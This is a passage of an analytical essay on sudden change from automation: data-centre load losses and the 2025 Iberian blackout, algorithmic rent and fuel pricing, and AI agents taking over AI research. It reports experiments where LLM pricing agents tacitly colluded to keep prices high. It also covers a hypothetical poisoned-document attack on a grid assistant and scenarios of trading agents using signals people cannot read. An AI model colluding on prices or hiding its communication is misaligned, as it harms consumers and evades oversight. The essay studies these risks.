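The hazard grew while regulators were studying it. Data centres disconnected about 1,500 MW of demand in July 2024, about the same amount on 17 February 2025, and two and a half times as much in July 2026. The 2024 event raised the grid frequency to 60.047 Hz, about half the rise in 2026. A larger loss could be harder to manage, particularly at night or on a mild day. Savalia points out that some power stations may then already be running at their minimum output, unable to cut further.

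These warnings came and reached the right people, unlike in Christiano's scenario, where the medium-sized warnings never come. According to Certrec's *NERC Level 2 Industry Recommendation*, NERC set up a task force on large electricity users in August 2024. In January 2025, nearly six weeks before the second event, NERC published its review of the first and asked whether such users should have to register with it. Later in 2025, NERC issued a Level 2 alert, which recommends steps that recipients may decline to take.

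NERC issued a more urgent Level 3 alert in May 2026. It asked grid companies for measures including yearly studies of grid stability near data centres, devices to record faults, and better communication with the sites, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NERC Signals Rare Level 3 Alert on Large Loads and Data Centers* (2026). NERC addressed the grid companies because its standards did not apply to data centres. A NERC working group had concluded in March that the existing standards were inadequate for large users. NERC planned to move quickly on new ones, according to its timetable, which is quoted in Texas RE's *Large Load Accelerated Action Plan* (2026).

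On 16 July 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC, which it oversees, to write mandatory standards (Patel (2026), in *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*). The first set is due by 31 December. The largest loss occurred on 22 July, six days after the order.

The new rules have since advanced, but NERC has put off the hardest part, a minimum ride-through requirement, which is due in 2027. Its first standards passed their final industry ballot in October and, as drafted, apply to sites of at least 50 MW that connect at 100,000 volts or more (Walton (2026), in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). An earlier draft of the criteria for registering with NERC started at 20 MW and 60,000 volts. NERC and PJM each sent proposals to the federal commission in November (Patel (2026), in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load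 Reliability Requirements*). PJM's proposal is meant to keep data centres connected during disturbances, while NERC's first standards will cover the terms on which data centres connect and the data that planners need to model them.

Texas's utility commission acted sooner, approving its own requirement in July 2026 that took effect on 1 August, DiGangi (2026) reports in *Texas PUC approves ‘ride-through’ rules for data centers*. NERC's working group has suggested using it as the baseline for the rest of the country, according to Henry (2026), in *Large Load Risk*. The Texas rule also covers how data centres return to the grid, because several thousand megawatts coming back at once would itself disturb the grid.

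Three years from the first large loss to a general ride-through rule is slow, given that the risk more than doubled in two years, but the delay is understandable. NERC had no authority over data centres and first had to define them as a new category of grid user. The events did no lasting damage, and operators handled the largest one with 21 minutes to spare. Ride-through also costs money. Savalia expects some sites to need only different settings, while others need new firmware or a redesign that takes years, and some existing equipment cannot do it. His employer would have to pay for such changes. He argues that the industry should help write the rules, but also that it should accept them.

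The last of those reasons, however, makes delay expensive, because every data centre that opens before the rule takes effect may need rebuilding. The grid industry had also seen this problem before, when wind and solar plants disconnected too readily during minor faults. PJM agreed voluntary guidelines for those plants in 2019, and Savalia notes that mandatory standards eventually replaced voluntary guidance for them. In this case, data centres spread faster than the institution could adapt, although operators could manage the disturbance itself.

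### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

Rising voltage did start a large cascade in Spain and Portugal, which lost power across their mainlands at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), a summary by the association of European grid operators, calls it the most severe blackout in Europe for more than 20 years and the first of its kind. Spain lost 25,638 MW of demand and Portugal lost 5,900 MW, according to Digital Substation. Operators restored the Portuguese grid by 0:22 the next morning and the Spanish one by 4:00 (Meyer-Tien, in *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage*).

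The cascade involved reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. A generator that absorbs reactive power holds the voltage down. If that generator disconnects, the voltage rises and may pass the limit at which another generator's protection disconnects it too.

Around noon, power had begun to swing back and forth across the European grid. Operators stopped the swings by reducing exports to France and reconnecting lines in southern Spain, among other steps. This worked, but it left the lines more lightly loaded, so the voltage rose. The main sequence comes from the briefing on ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), which 49 experts produced, and the last entry from T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026):

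| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of wind and solar generation disconnects near Granada. |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW of solar generation disconnects in Badajoz. |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW of wind and solar disconnects in five provinces. |
| 12:33:19 | Iberian generators begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe. |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect. |
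| 12:33:23 | The direct-current link to France disconnects and the Iberian grid collapses. |

The collapse came 26 seconds after the first of these losses. Each of the first three losses was larger than the one before, as we would expect if *m* were above 1. But the experts could not establish why most of the units in those losses disconnected. WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'* (2026) explains that the units' owners had no recordings of the faults. Many clocks were also too poorly synchronised to settle the exact order of events. Some units may have disconnected for reasons unrelated to the earlier losses.

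As the frequency fell, the grid's automatic last defence cut off customers to bring demand back into line with supply. That suits a shortage of generation, but this blackout began with too much voltage. Customers' equipment had been helping to hold the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, and disconnecting it removed that help. Other automatic devices worked much better. They separated Iberia from its neighbours, and the only noticeable effect in the rest of Europe was a brief disturbance in south-western France.

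### Whether more automatic voltage control would have helped

Automatic switching probably would have helped. Spain switched its shunt reactors by hand, and operators had disconnected some of them when the earlier swings pulled the voltage down. At 12:32, only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected, and ENTSO-E's experts found that staff could not connect the rest in time. heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* attributes this to a lack of automation, because people were operating equipment that had to respond in seconds.

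Spain's wind and solar plants automatically absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, so they absorbed less when they produced less, even if voltage was rising. Conventional power stations had to follow a reactive power target only 75% of the time, no rule said how quickly they had to react, and they faced no penalty for missing it. In Virginia, generators near the data centres absorbed a large amount of reactive power as voltage rose, and some capacitor banks disconnected automatically. The comparison supports controls that respond to voltage automatically, although PJM is also part of a far larger grid that would have been harder to bring down in any case.

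Faster reactors might still have acted too late, because Spain allowed its lines to run so close to the voltage at which generators could disconnect. Its highest-voltage lines could run at up to 435,000 volts, compared with 420,000 in Portugal. Meyer-Tien reports that generators could switch themselves off at 435,000 or 440,000 volts. At least ten disconnections also broke the existing rules, according to T&D World. ENTSO-E's experts name no single root cause, and their recommendations cover voltage limits and protection settings as well as automatic control.

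The kind of automation therefore matters as well as the amount. The disconnections in Spain's cascade were automatic, as they were in Virginia, but those devices protected a particular solar farm or server hall regardless of the effect on the grid. The devices Spain lacked would have responded to the condition of the grid as a whole. A grid can have plenty of devices that protect individual sites and too few that protect the whole system, because owners will pay to protect their own equipment but have little reason to pay to protect everyone else's.

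### AI agents in control rooms and power markets

None of the causes that investigators named in Virginia or Iberia involved AI. But *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review from Australia's national science agency, reports that operators of critical infrastructure are adopting generative AI and AI agents faster than they are developing ways to check them. Some staff consult public chatbots about faults or code without approval, so an official list of AI systems could miss this use.

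The paper's power grid example is hypothetical. A grid operator buys an AI assistant that reads manuals, incident tickets and network maps, and helps staff diagnose problems and plan maintenance. An attacker tampers with one of the documents the assistant relies on. During an emergency, the assistant recommends a switching action that looks routine but is unsafe, and a tired employee accepts it. Other software then reuses the same false information, so the mistake spreads and becomes harder to trace.

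The assistant in this story has information but no formal authority. It gains some authority in practice because the operator is too busy to check its advice. Thapa and colleagues recommend limiting what such systems can do and requiring a person's approval for risky actions. Approval only helps when there is time for it. Nobody could have approved anything useful in the last 26 seconds in Spain, but an engineer choosing protection settings or planning next month's maintenance can take days. Slower decisions like these shaped both events. If many companies relied on one model to make them, they could end up with matching settings again, as the data centre industry did by copying designs.

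Power markets offer AI agents more direct authority. In Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, three researchers at Germany's Fraunhofer institute for communication systems imagine a grid where agents trade electricity for power companies and for groups of small producers that sell together. They describe several ways in which this could go wrong:

- Agents treat one another's purchases as a sign that the price will rise, and buy too. The price moves away from the real cost of electricity until the bubble bursts.
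- An agent raises its price slightly, a rival's agent matches it, and both learn that high prices pay. Nobody has agreed to anything, but customers pay more.
- Some agents follow trends, others bet against them, and a third group sends misleading signals to profit from the first. Prices swing in ways that nobody can predict.
- Agents that learn to cooperate develop their own signals, which people may be unable to interpret.

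The first two could reinforce each other, because a rising market makes it easier for sellers to keep raising prices together. The study also cites a simulation of competing charging stations for electric cars, in which pricing agents colluded moderately. But these are mostly scenarios that the researchers built from earlier work, and they report no case of AI agents disrupting a real grid. They also accept that mature trading agents would not follow prices blindly, and that agents betting against a trend can steady a market. The likelihood of trouble would depend on the mix of agents, which we cannot learn from the scenarios.

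A bad price need not threaten the electricity supply, just as the Flash Crash closed no factories. The danger would be greater if agents also controlled batteries, solar farms or car chargers and all changed output at once. ENTSO-E's experts found that when plants of the Spanish type change output quickly, voltage also changes quickly, sometimes by as much as when operators switch a large piece of equipment. A thousand agents that correctly read the same price signal could therefore disturb the grid without colluding or making a mistake. Limiting how fast each plant can change output would reduce that risk, whatever software did the trading. To find out how tight the limit must be, researchers would have to simulate the trading agents and the physical grid together, because a model of the market alone doesn't include voltage.

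## Rents and fuel prices: software that sets prices for competing firms

Pricing software can affect a market for years without being noticed, because a tenant who pays slightly too much has no way to tell. Grid operators in Virginia, by contrast, knew within seconds that something had happened. In the United States, many competing apartment buildings get their price recommendations from the same company. In Germany, rival petrol stations seem to have adopted programs that react to one another's prices. Economists have found evidence of higher prices in both markets. Neither case involves today's kind of AI agent. The rental estimates come mainly from statistical forecasting software, and the economists who studied the petrol stations never saw the programs.

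### How the rent software works

RealPage, a company in Texas, is the largest US seller of software that recommends rents. According to the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), RealPage's two main products, YieldStar and the newer AI Revenue Management, gather landlords' rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and acceptances, and forecasts of how many flats will be occupied. These data, which competitors could not normally see, come straight from the programs that landlords use to collect rent and manage leases. A third product, Lease Rent Options (LRO), uses figures that landlords enter themselves.

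AI Revenue Management uses one model to predict how likely a prospective tenant is to apply for a flat, and two to predict whether a current tenant will renew. It combines these forecasts with other data to estimate supply and demand in the building, then recommends a rent for each type of flat. The manager can click "Accept Rates" or "Review Rates". Managers have the final say, but they reportedly accept 80 to 90% of recommendations (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026, *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*).

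Each recommendation balances higher rent against the risk of an empty flat. The landlord association AAMD points out in *The Myth Of Computerized Price Fixing In Rental Housing* that a day's rent on an empty flat is lost for good. But a landlord who fills every flat at once has probably charged too little. The best rent depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage of tenants a landlord loses by raising the rent 1%.

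That percentage depends heavily on what other landlords do. By Calder-Wang and Kim's median estimates, a building that raises its rent by 1% alone loses 4.79% of its tenants, but only 1.93% if the whole market does the same. Suppose a building has 100 tenants who pay $2,000 a month, and that each flat costs the landlord $1,600 a month to let (an invented figure). A 1% increase then has these effects:

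| Who raises the rent to $2,020 | Tenants | Monthly profit |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | $40,000 |
| This building alone | 95.2 | $39,988 |
| Every building | 98.1 | $41,189 |

Landlords gain about 3% from the increase if they act together, but nothing if they act alone. Much of the dispute about RealPage is about whether its software in effect uses the first elasticity, under which each building competes, or the second, under which the buildings behave as if they had one owner. Calder-Wang and Kim could not tell which from public information. The Department of Justice alleged that the software also contained "guardrails", rules that override the model in ways that tend to push rents above the competitive level.

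### What happened to rents

RealPage defends its software by saying that it follows demand. According to its FAQ, a building's own supply and demand matter much more than a competitor's rents, and the company stresses that landlords may change or ignore a recommendation. AAMD adds that the programs recommend a lower rent when flats stay empty.

A recession is a good test of this defence because software that follows demand should then cut rents faster than a human manager would, while coordination between landlords should keep rents up. Calder-Wang and Kim compared buildings that used pricing software with similar buildings in the same city that did not. They took rents and occupancy rates from a commercial database that covered the 50 largest metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019 and included 37,216 buildings in 2019. No list of the software's users existed, so the researchers assembled one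 from archived conference surveys, press releases and social media profiles.

The defence passed this test. Between 2008 and 2010, buildings with the software charged lower rents and had fewer empty flats than buildings without it. During the recovery from 2014 to 2016, they charged higher rents and had more empty flats. The second pattern is harder to interpret because either good forecasting or coordination would produce it.

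To separate the two, Calder-Wang and Kim compared neighbourhoods by how many buildings used the same software. Where more did, its users charged higher rents and had more empty flats, which better forecasting alone should not cause. The share of buildings using a different company's software made no significant difference. They then modelled how renters in ten cities choose between flats, to test whether the software's users priced as if maximising their individual profits or their joint profit. Joint profit fitted better among users of the same software, but not across users of rival products.

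The paper estimates that this added an average of $25 a month to the rent of a flat in 2019. About 4.2 million flats used the software. The paper puts the total at about $1.5 billion a year, although its rounded figures multiply to $1.26 billion.

The result depends on the demand model and on an assumption about costs. If landlords' costs happened to rise most where the software was most common, the test could wrongly indicate coordination. RealPage bought LRO in December 2017, but the researchers found no sign that the merger raised rents in the following year. They think the company had not yet combined the two products. Even if the $25 is right, the cause may not be collusion, because sharing information can change prices without it. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) have begun trying to separate these effects in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*.

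The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) gave a larger estimate. It put the cost of coordination at $70 a month for each flat whose rent the software sets, or $3.8 billion in total in 2023, and called this a likely lower bound. Axios' *Pricing software adds billions to rental costs, White House says* (2024) reports RealPage's complaint that the council had never contacted it.

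The Council of Economic Advisers' *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024) shows that the council's estimate depends on Calder-Wang and Kim's work. The council took their two elasticities and drew a straight line between them, so that the more flats in a market use the software, the fewer tenants a rent increase drives away. With a quarter of flats using it, for example, a 1% rent increase drives away about 4.1% of tenants instead of 4.79%. The council assumed that users coordinate and calculated what this would cost, whereas Calder-Wang and Kim tested whether they do. Both estimates leave out the savings to tenants when the software cuts rents in a downturn.

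### Settlements and new laws

Renters began suing RealPage and about 50 large landlords in late 2022. The Department of Justice sued RealPage in August 2024 and later added six property managers to its case. It settled with RealPage in November 2025. RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing (Rico, 2025, Associated Press). A federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*), so no court has ruled on whether the government's account of the software was correct.

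The settlement attacks the link between competing buildings and leaves the automation in place:

- When the software calculates a rent, it may use the building's own data and public information, but generally not private data from competitors.
- RealPage may train its models on competitors' private data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases.
- Its current models may not learn from differences between areas smaller than a state.
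- Any limit on how far rents can rise must apply equally to how far they can fall, and each landlord must choose it separately.
- RealPage may not make it hard for landlords to reject a recommendation. If they let the software accept recommendations automatically, they must set the conditions themselves.

A monitor will check compliance for three years. The software can still cut rents when flats are empty, so if the restrictions work, tenants should keep the benefit that Calder-Wang and Kim found in the recession. But landlords would still use one company's models, and a model trained on year-old rents that were too high might keep recommending rents that are somewhat too high.

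A federal court approved settlements of nearly $360 million in the renters' case in October 2026 (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The money covers leases over about seven years, but it equals roughly a quarter of the extra rent that Calder-Wang and Kim estimate for a single year. The companies that settled deny wrongdoing, according to the official settlement site (Angeion Group, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*).

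That court had earlier declined to treat the arrangement as ordinary price-fixing, which is automatically illegal, and chose instead to weigh its harms against its benefits. *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026) lists among the court's reasons that landlords had joined at different times, had not communicated directly and had not fully delegated their pricing to the algorithm. Having a person review the algorithm's prices can therefore make a legal difference, even if that person accepts nine in ten of them and rents barely change.

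Some states passed laws on pricing algorithms without waiting for the courts. California and New York did so in 2025, and Connecticut's law took effect on 1 January 2026 (Baker McKenzie, 2026). New Jersey's governor signed a fourth law in July 2026, and it applies from July 2027 (Greenberg Traurig's *New Jersey Enacts Algorithmic Rent-Setting Law*). California's law covers pricing software in general, while the other three concern housing. JD Supra's *New York Prohibits Use of Pricing Algorithms for Rent-Setting* lists seven cities with bans, including Philadelphia, San Francisco and Minneapolis. Seattle fines landlords $7,500 each time they use such a service to help set a rent (Shelterforce's *Legislators Push Back Against 'Rent-Setting' Software*, 2025).

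RealPage challenged the New York law in court, arguing that its software gives advice and that the constitution protects advice as speech (RealPage's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Its Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, 2025). A federal judge found the company "marginally" likely to win on this point and temporarily blocked enforcement (Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law*). The state has asked the judge to reconsider. If RealPage's argument succeeds, legislators may find it easier to regulate software that sets prices by itself than software that recommends them to a person.

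Terziev and Gulker (2026) object to the state laws for another reason in *Rent-setting algorithms require targeted regulation, not new laws*, written for the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank. They argue that a patchwork of vague rules leaves companies unsure what is legal, and that a program's effect on tenants depends on its data and goals. The evidence from the recession supports the second point, so a city that bans every rent algorithm also bans the ones that would have lowered rents.

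### German petrol stations

RealPage's customers shared one company's software and data. Prices might also rise if competitors used separate programs that learned from one another's behaviour, as the Fraunhofer researchers imagined for electricity traders. The best evidence that this has happened comes from a study of German petrol stations by the economists Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu, released as a working paper in 2020 and published in final form in 2024.

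German stations must report every price change to a public database, but not what software they use. Assad and colleagues therefore used stations' pricing behaviour to infer which ones had adopted pricing software. They looked for sudden, lasting shifts in how often a station changed its price, how large the changes were and how quickly it reacted to a nearby rival. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these shifts happened at around the same time. Many of the shifts came in 2017, when pricing software had become widely available.

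A station might adopt pricing software because its profits were already changing, which makes it hard to tell whether the software affected profits. To reduce this problem, Assad and colleagues predicted each station's adoption from adoption by other stations of the same brand, since a decision at headquarters depends little on conditions at any one station.

Margins, the difference between the retail price and the wholesale cost, did not rise at stations that adopted the software but had no local rival. In places with two stations, margins did not change when only one adopted it. When both did, margins rose by 28%, according to the 2020 version of the paper. If the software had raised margins only by forecasting demand better, stations without rivals should have gained too.

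The rise began about a year after both stations had adopted the software. This delay fits programs that slowly learn not to undercut each other, but it is indirect evidence. The researchers could not check whether the two stations had bought their software from the same supplier. Calder-Wang and Kim, writing in February 2026, knew of no other empirical study of algorithmic collusion, so the finding still lacks a direct replication in another petrol market.

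### How two programs can learn to keep prices high

Suppose two stations each choose between €1.80 and €1.70 a litre every morning. The table shows one station's daily profit:

| | Rival charges €1.80 | Rival charges €1.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Station charges €1.80 | €1,000 | €200 |
| Station charges €1.70 | €1,400 | €600 |

On any single day, a station earns more by charging the lower price, whatever its rival charges. If two stations consider only that day's earnings, each will charge €1.70 and earn €600.

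Now suppose that the rival's program has come to copy whatever the station charged the day before. Undercutting brings in €1,400 today but provokes a low price tomorrow. To compare plans, count each day's profit as worth 0.9 times the previous day's:

- Charging €1.80 every day is worth 1,000/(1 − 0.9) = €10,000.
- Undercutting for one day and then returning to €1.80 is worth 1,400 + 0.9 × 200 + 0.81 × 10,000 = €9,680.
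- Charging €1.70 from now on is worth 1,400 + 0.9 × 600/(1 − 0.9) = €6,800.

Keeping the price at €1.80 is worth the most to the station. If the rival's program is learning too, and the station answers price cuts in the same way, the rival has the same reason to stay at €1.80. The programs have not exchanged messages or made an agreement, which competition authorities usually look for. The high price is the best plan only if future profits count for enough. If each day's profit counts half as much as the previous day's, all three plans are worth €2,000. If it counts for less than half, undercutting is worth more.

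A program can discover this by trial and error. In a common method called Q-learning, it keeps a table estimating the long-run profit from each price, given what both sellers charged last time. It usually picks the price with the highest estimate, occasionally tries another, and adjusts the estimate for the price it chose towards what it then earns. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues simulated pairs of these programs, which settled on prices well above the competitive level. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both prices then climbed back over several rounds.

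The simulated programs took about 850,000 rounds on average to settle on their prices. At one price change a minute, that is more than a year and a half of continuous losses and experiments, which no petrol company would knowingly accept. Economists have also questioned what the simulations show. Two programs can end up with high prices simply because they tested undercutting too rarely to find out that it pays, in which case a better program would undercut and end the high prices. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found in 2022 that prices stayed close to the competitive level after a small design change that had the programs also work out what they *would* have earned at other prices.

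### Language models as price setters

Language models may not need the 850,000 rounds, because their training data already includes a great deal about pricing. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer tested this in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024). They put pairs of agents based on GPT-4, a model from 2023, in a simulated market much like Calvano's. In every round, each agent received past prices and sales and could write notes to use in later rounds. The researchers told each agent to maximise its long-run profit, but did not tell the agents to cooperate or let them communicate.

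Within 300 rounds, the agents were charging more than the competitive price. They charged less when their instructions mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually brings more sales, but their prices were still above the competitive level. In their notes, some agents gave the risk of a price war as a reason not to cut prices. A shop owner could reasonably have written either version of the instructions without seeing any harm in it.

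Later experiments suggest the effect is fragile. Jussi Keppo and colleagues found that language-model agents raised prices less when they differed in patience or in the data they could see, when more of them competed, or when one faced a Q-learning program. Differences in model size did not lower prices. Real competitors differ in many of these ways, so a test with two identical agents probably overstates the danger. This is less reassuring for the rental market, where one supplier served so many competitors.

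Variety among models might therefore reduce coordinated pricing, as it is meant to reduce correlated errors in trading. But a bank has some reason to want a different model from its competitors, because it loses money if they all make the same mistake. A landlord has no such reason, because sharing a pricing model with competitors may increase its earnings.

### Why outsiders took so long to notice

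Calder-Wang and Kim's data show that the rent software spread gradually. LRO was recommending rents by 2005. About 15% of apartments reportedly used such software by 2011, and by 2019 a quarter of the buildings in their sample did, including buildings run by all 20 of the largest management companies. The first lawsuits came in 2022, and the federal settlement took effect more than 20 years after the first products. The change was abrupt by the definition used here, because most of it was over before the responsible institutions acted. But it was abrupt only because nobody noticed it, and a competition authority that had known what to look for would have had a decade to respond.

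The software was designed to raise revenue, which its owners wanted, so no proxy objective had gone wrong either. The cost fell on tenants, who could not compare their rent with what it would have been without the software. This resembles the drift Christiano described, except that he expected owners to be deceived too, and there is no sign that these owners were. The case does not resemble a cascade, because the effect stayed within one sector and a court could order changes to the software.

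In the United States, landlords and software companies had announced adoption of the software in press releases, but leases were private. In Germany, petrol prices were public to the minute, but adoption was secret. In both cases, researchers had to reconstruct the missing data years later. An authority with both kinds of data could have run the same comparisons while the software was still spreading.

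Even then it would have had only statistical evidence. Calder-Wang and Kim suggest that investigators use tests like theirs to decide when to demand access to an algorithm. Access to RealPage's algorithm could show which elasticity the software uses. Access to a language model would show less, because its pricing strategy may depend on a sentence in its instructions. An authority would also have to run the model against simulated competitors and see whether it cuts its price when they cut theirs.

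## Software and AI research: the field that has handed over most work

Inside the companies that build AI, agents took over most of the programming in less than two years, while rent software took more than a decade to spread. The agents write code, run it, read the error messages and try again, sometimes for hours. The people who delegate this work also build the agents, so better agents can help make better ones. If this speeds up AI progress, other institutions will have less time to adapt.

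### How code passed to AI agents

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a skilled person would need for the tasks an AI agent can complete about half the time. In March 2024, agents from the US company Anthropic could handle tasks of about four minutes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. By April 2026, METR put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, close to the limit of what its tasks could measure, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. That is a 240-fold increase in 25 months, or a doubling about every three months.

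In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would write 90% of all code within three to six months, according to a report in The Information published after the deadline. AI's share of the code that Anthropic approved rose from a low single-digit percentage at the start of 2025 to over 80% by May 2026, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a review by academics and staff of AI companies. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic said Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026).

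These figures come from Anthropic and describe only Anthropic. A false statement in a securities filing can have legal consequences, but Anthropic also has reason to impress investors with its product. Google and OpenAI report that their staff use AI in almost all technical work, so Anthropic is probably not unusual among AI developers. It may still be far ahead of a bank or hospital that employs programmers.

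Two large rewrites show this change within single projects. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how its author supervised Claude as it translated Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, into another programming language, Rust. The original had about 535,000 lines, and the work took 11 days. GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines in about three and a half months. One engineer did most of this with a team's support. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that he put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

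Both accounts rely on reports from the engineers who did the work, and nobody ran the same project without AI for comparison. Rewrites also suit agents unusually well. An agent can compare the new program with the old one and correct its mistakes, while a team inventing a new product has no finished version to check against. Even so, Bun's rewrite averaged almost 49,000 lines a day over 11 days, far more than one supervisor could read carefully, so Sumner must have relied largely on automatic checks.

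### Code written and decisions made

AI can write a large share of the code while people still make many of the decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, people made most decisions about what to do, and Claude made most decisions about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject.

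More code need not mean much more progress either. In a 2025 discussion, Redwood Research, an AI safety group, guessed that engineers might become less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it cheap to produce code of little value. Valuable code may also have to wait for other work. Suppose that a researcher spends a share *p* of the week coding, and that AI makes coding *s* times as fast. If every project still needs the same amount of planning, discussion and interpretation, the researcher's overall speed rises by a factor of

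1 / [(1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*]

| Share of time once spent coding | Coding 8 times as fast | Coding 45 times as fast | Instant coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.3 | 4.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 4.7 | 8.3 | 10 |

If a researcher spends half the week coding and an AI agent takes over only that work, the researcher can at most double in speed, however fast the agent is. METR's Thomas Kwa applied similar reasoning to Anthropic's earlier report of an eightfold rise in code output. If other work were a strict bottleneck, a sensible team would not write eight times as much code, because it could not use the extra. So either code can replace some of the other work, or much of the extra code is less valuable. One reader suggested that easier coding lets a company test more product ideas without finding good ones any more often. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

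In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's survey asking staff how much faster they work was weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Earlier METR research had also shown that people find this hard to estimate.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate that comes closer to measuring who leads the work. It rates research and development tasks on a scale devised by Epoch AI, a research group, from level 0, where people work without AI, to level 5, where AI works without people. At level 4, AI does most of a task from a general instruction while people only supervise. By this measure, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, and none of the work was fully autonomous.

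IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains how Anthropic produced its 26% figure. About 15,000 tasks were sampled from July's staff records, messages and documents and sorted into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level. Both the records and the grading therefore came from the company being measured. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give outside evaluators enough access to monitor such figures.

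The rise from under 1% to 26% may also look more sudden than the underlying change was, because a task counts only when it reaches level 4. If many tasks were already just below that level, a modest improvement in Claude could have moved a large group of them up to it within a few months. The next rise could be equally steep for the same reason.

Choosing what to try next tests judgement better than writing the code does. The Next Web describes an internal experiment in which Claude suggested the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Its choices matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Research consists largely of such choices, but each one is small, and the experiment did not test whether Claude would have picked a worthwhile project.

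### How much faster AI research has become

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the strongest outside evidence on the speed of AI research. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed employees and examined internal data on models, computing power and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. METR took no payment, but Anthropic could remove confidential information before publication, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

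The public part relies mainly on an index that combines many AI tests into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic may have sped up more than its rivals, but METR also considered that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to the tests.

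METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. Other influences probably contributed in late 2025. Engineers contributed 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, but models improved only about twice as fast. Progress evidently did not speed up in proportion to the extra code, which is what we would expect from the table if research has other bottlenecks.

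A doubling is still large, and it surprised people who follow the field closely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. There is also still room to dispute whether a warning threshold has been crossed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed its early-warning threshold.

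### The feedback argument step by step

Chan and colleagues set out how this acceleration could feed on itself:

1. AI systems do a growing share of AI research, which has the same effect as hiring many more researchers.
2. These researchers find better algorithms, training data and methods, and so produce better AI systems.
3. The company puts the new systems to work on the next generation almost at once, without waiting for new chips.
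4. As AI improves faster, other fields meet new capabilities sooner and have less time to adapt to them.

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the short pieces of text that language models process). If an AI agent uses 500,000 tokens for a day of research, those computers could do the work of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. This assumes AI that matches top researchers but costs no more to run than today's models.

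More researchers do not guarantee faster progress, because the easiest discoveries come first. Let *A* be the quality of AI software and *E* the amount of research effort. Chan and colleagues use a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1 − *β*) × *E*^*λ*

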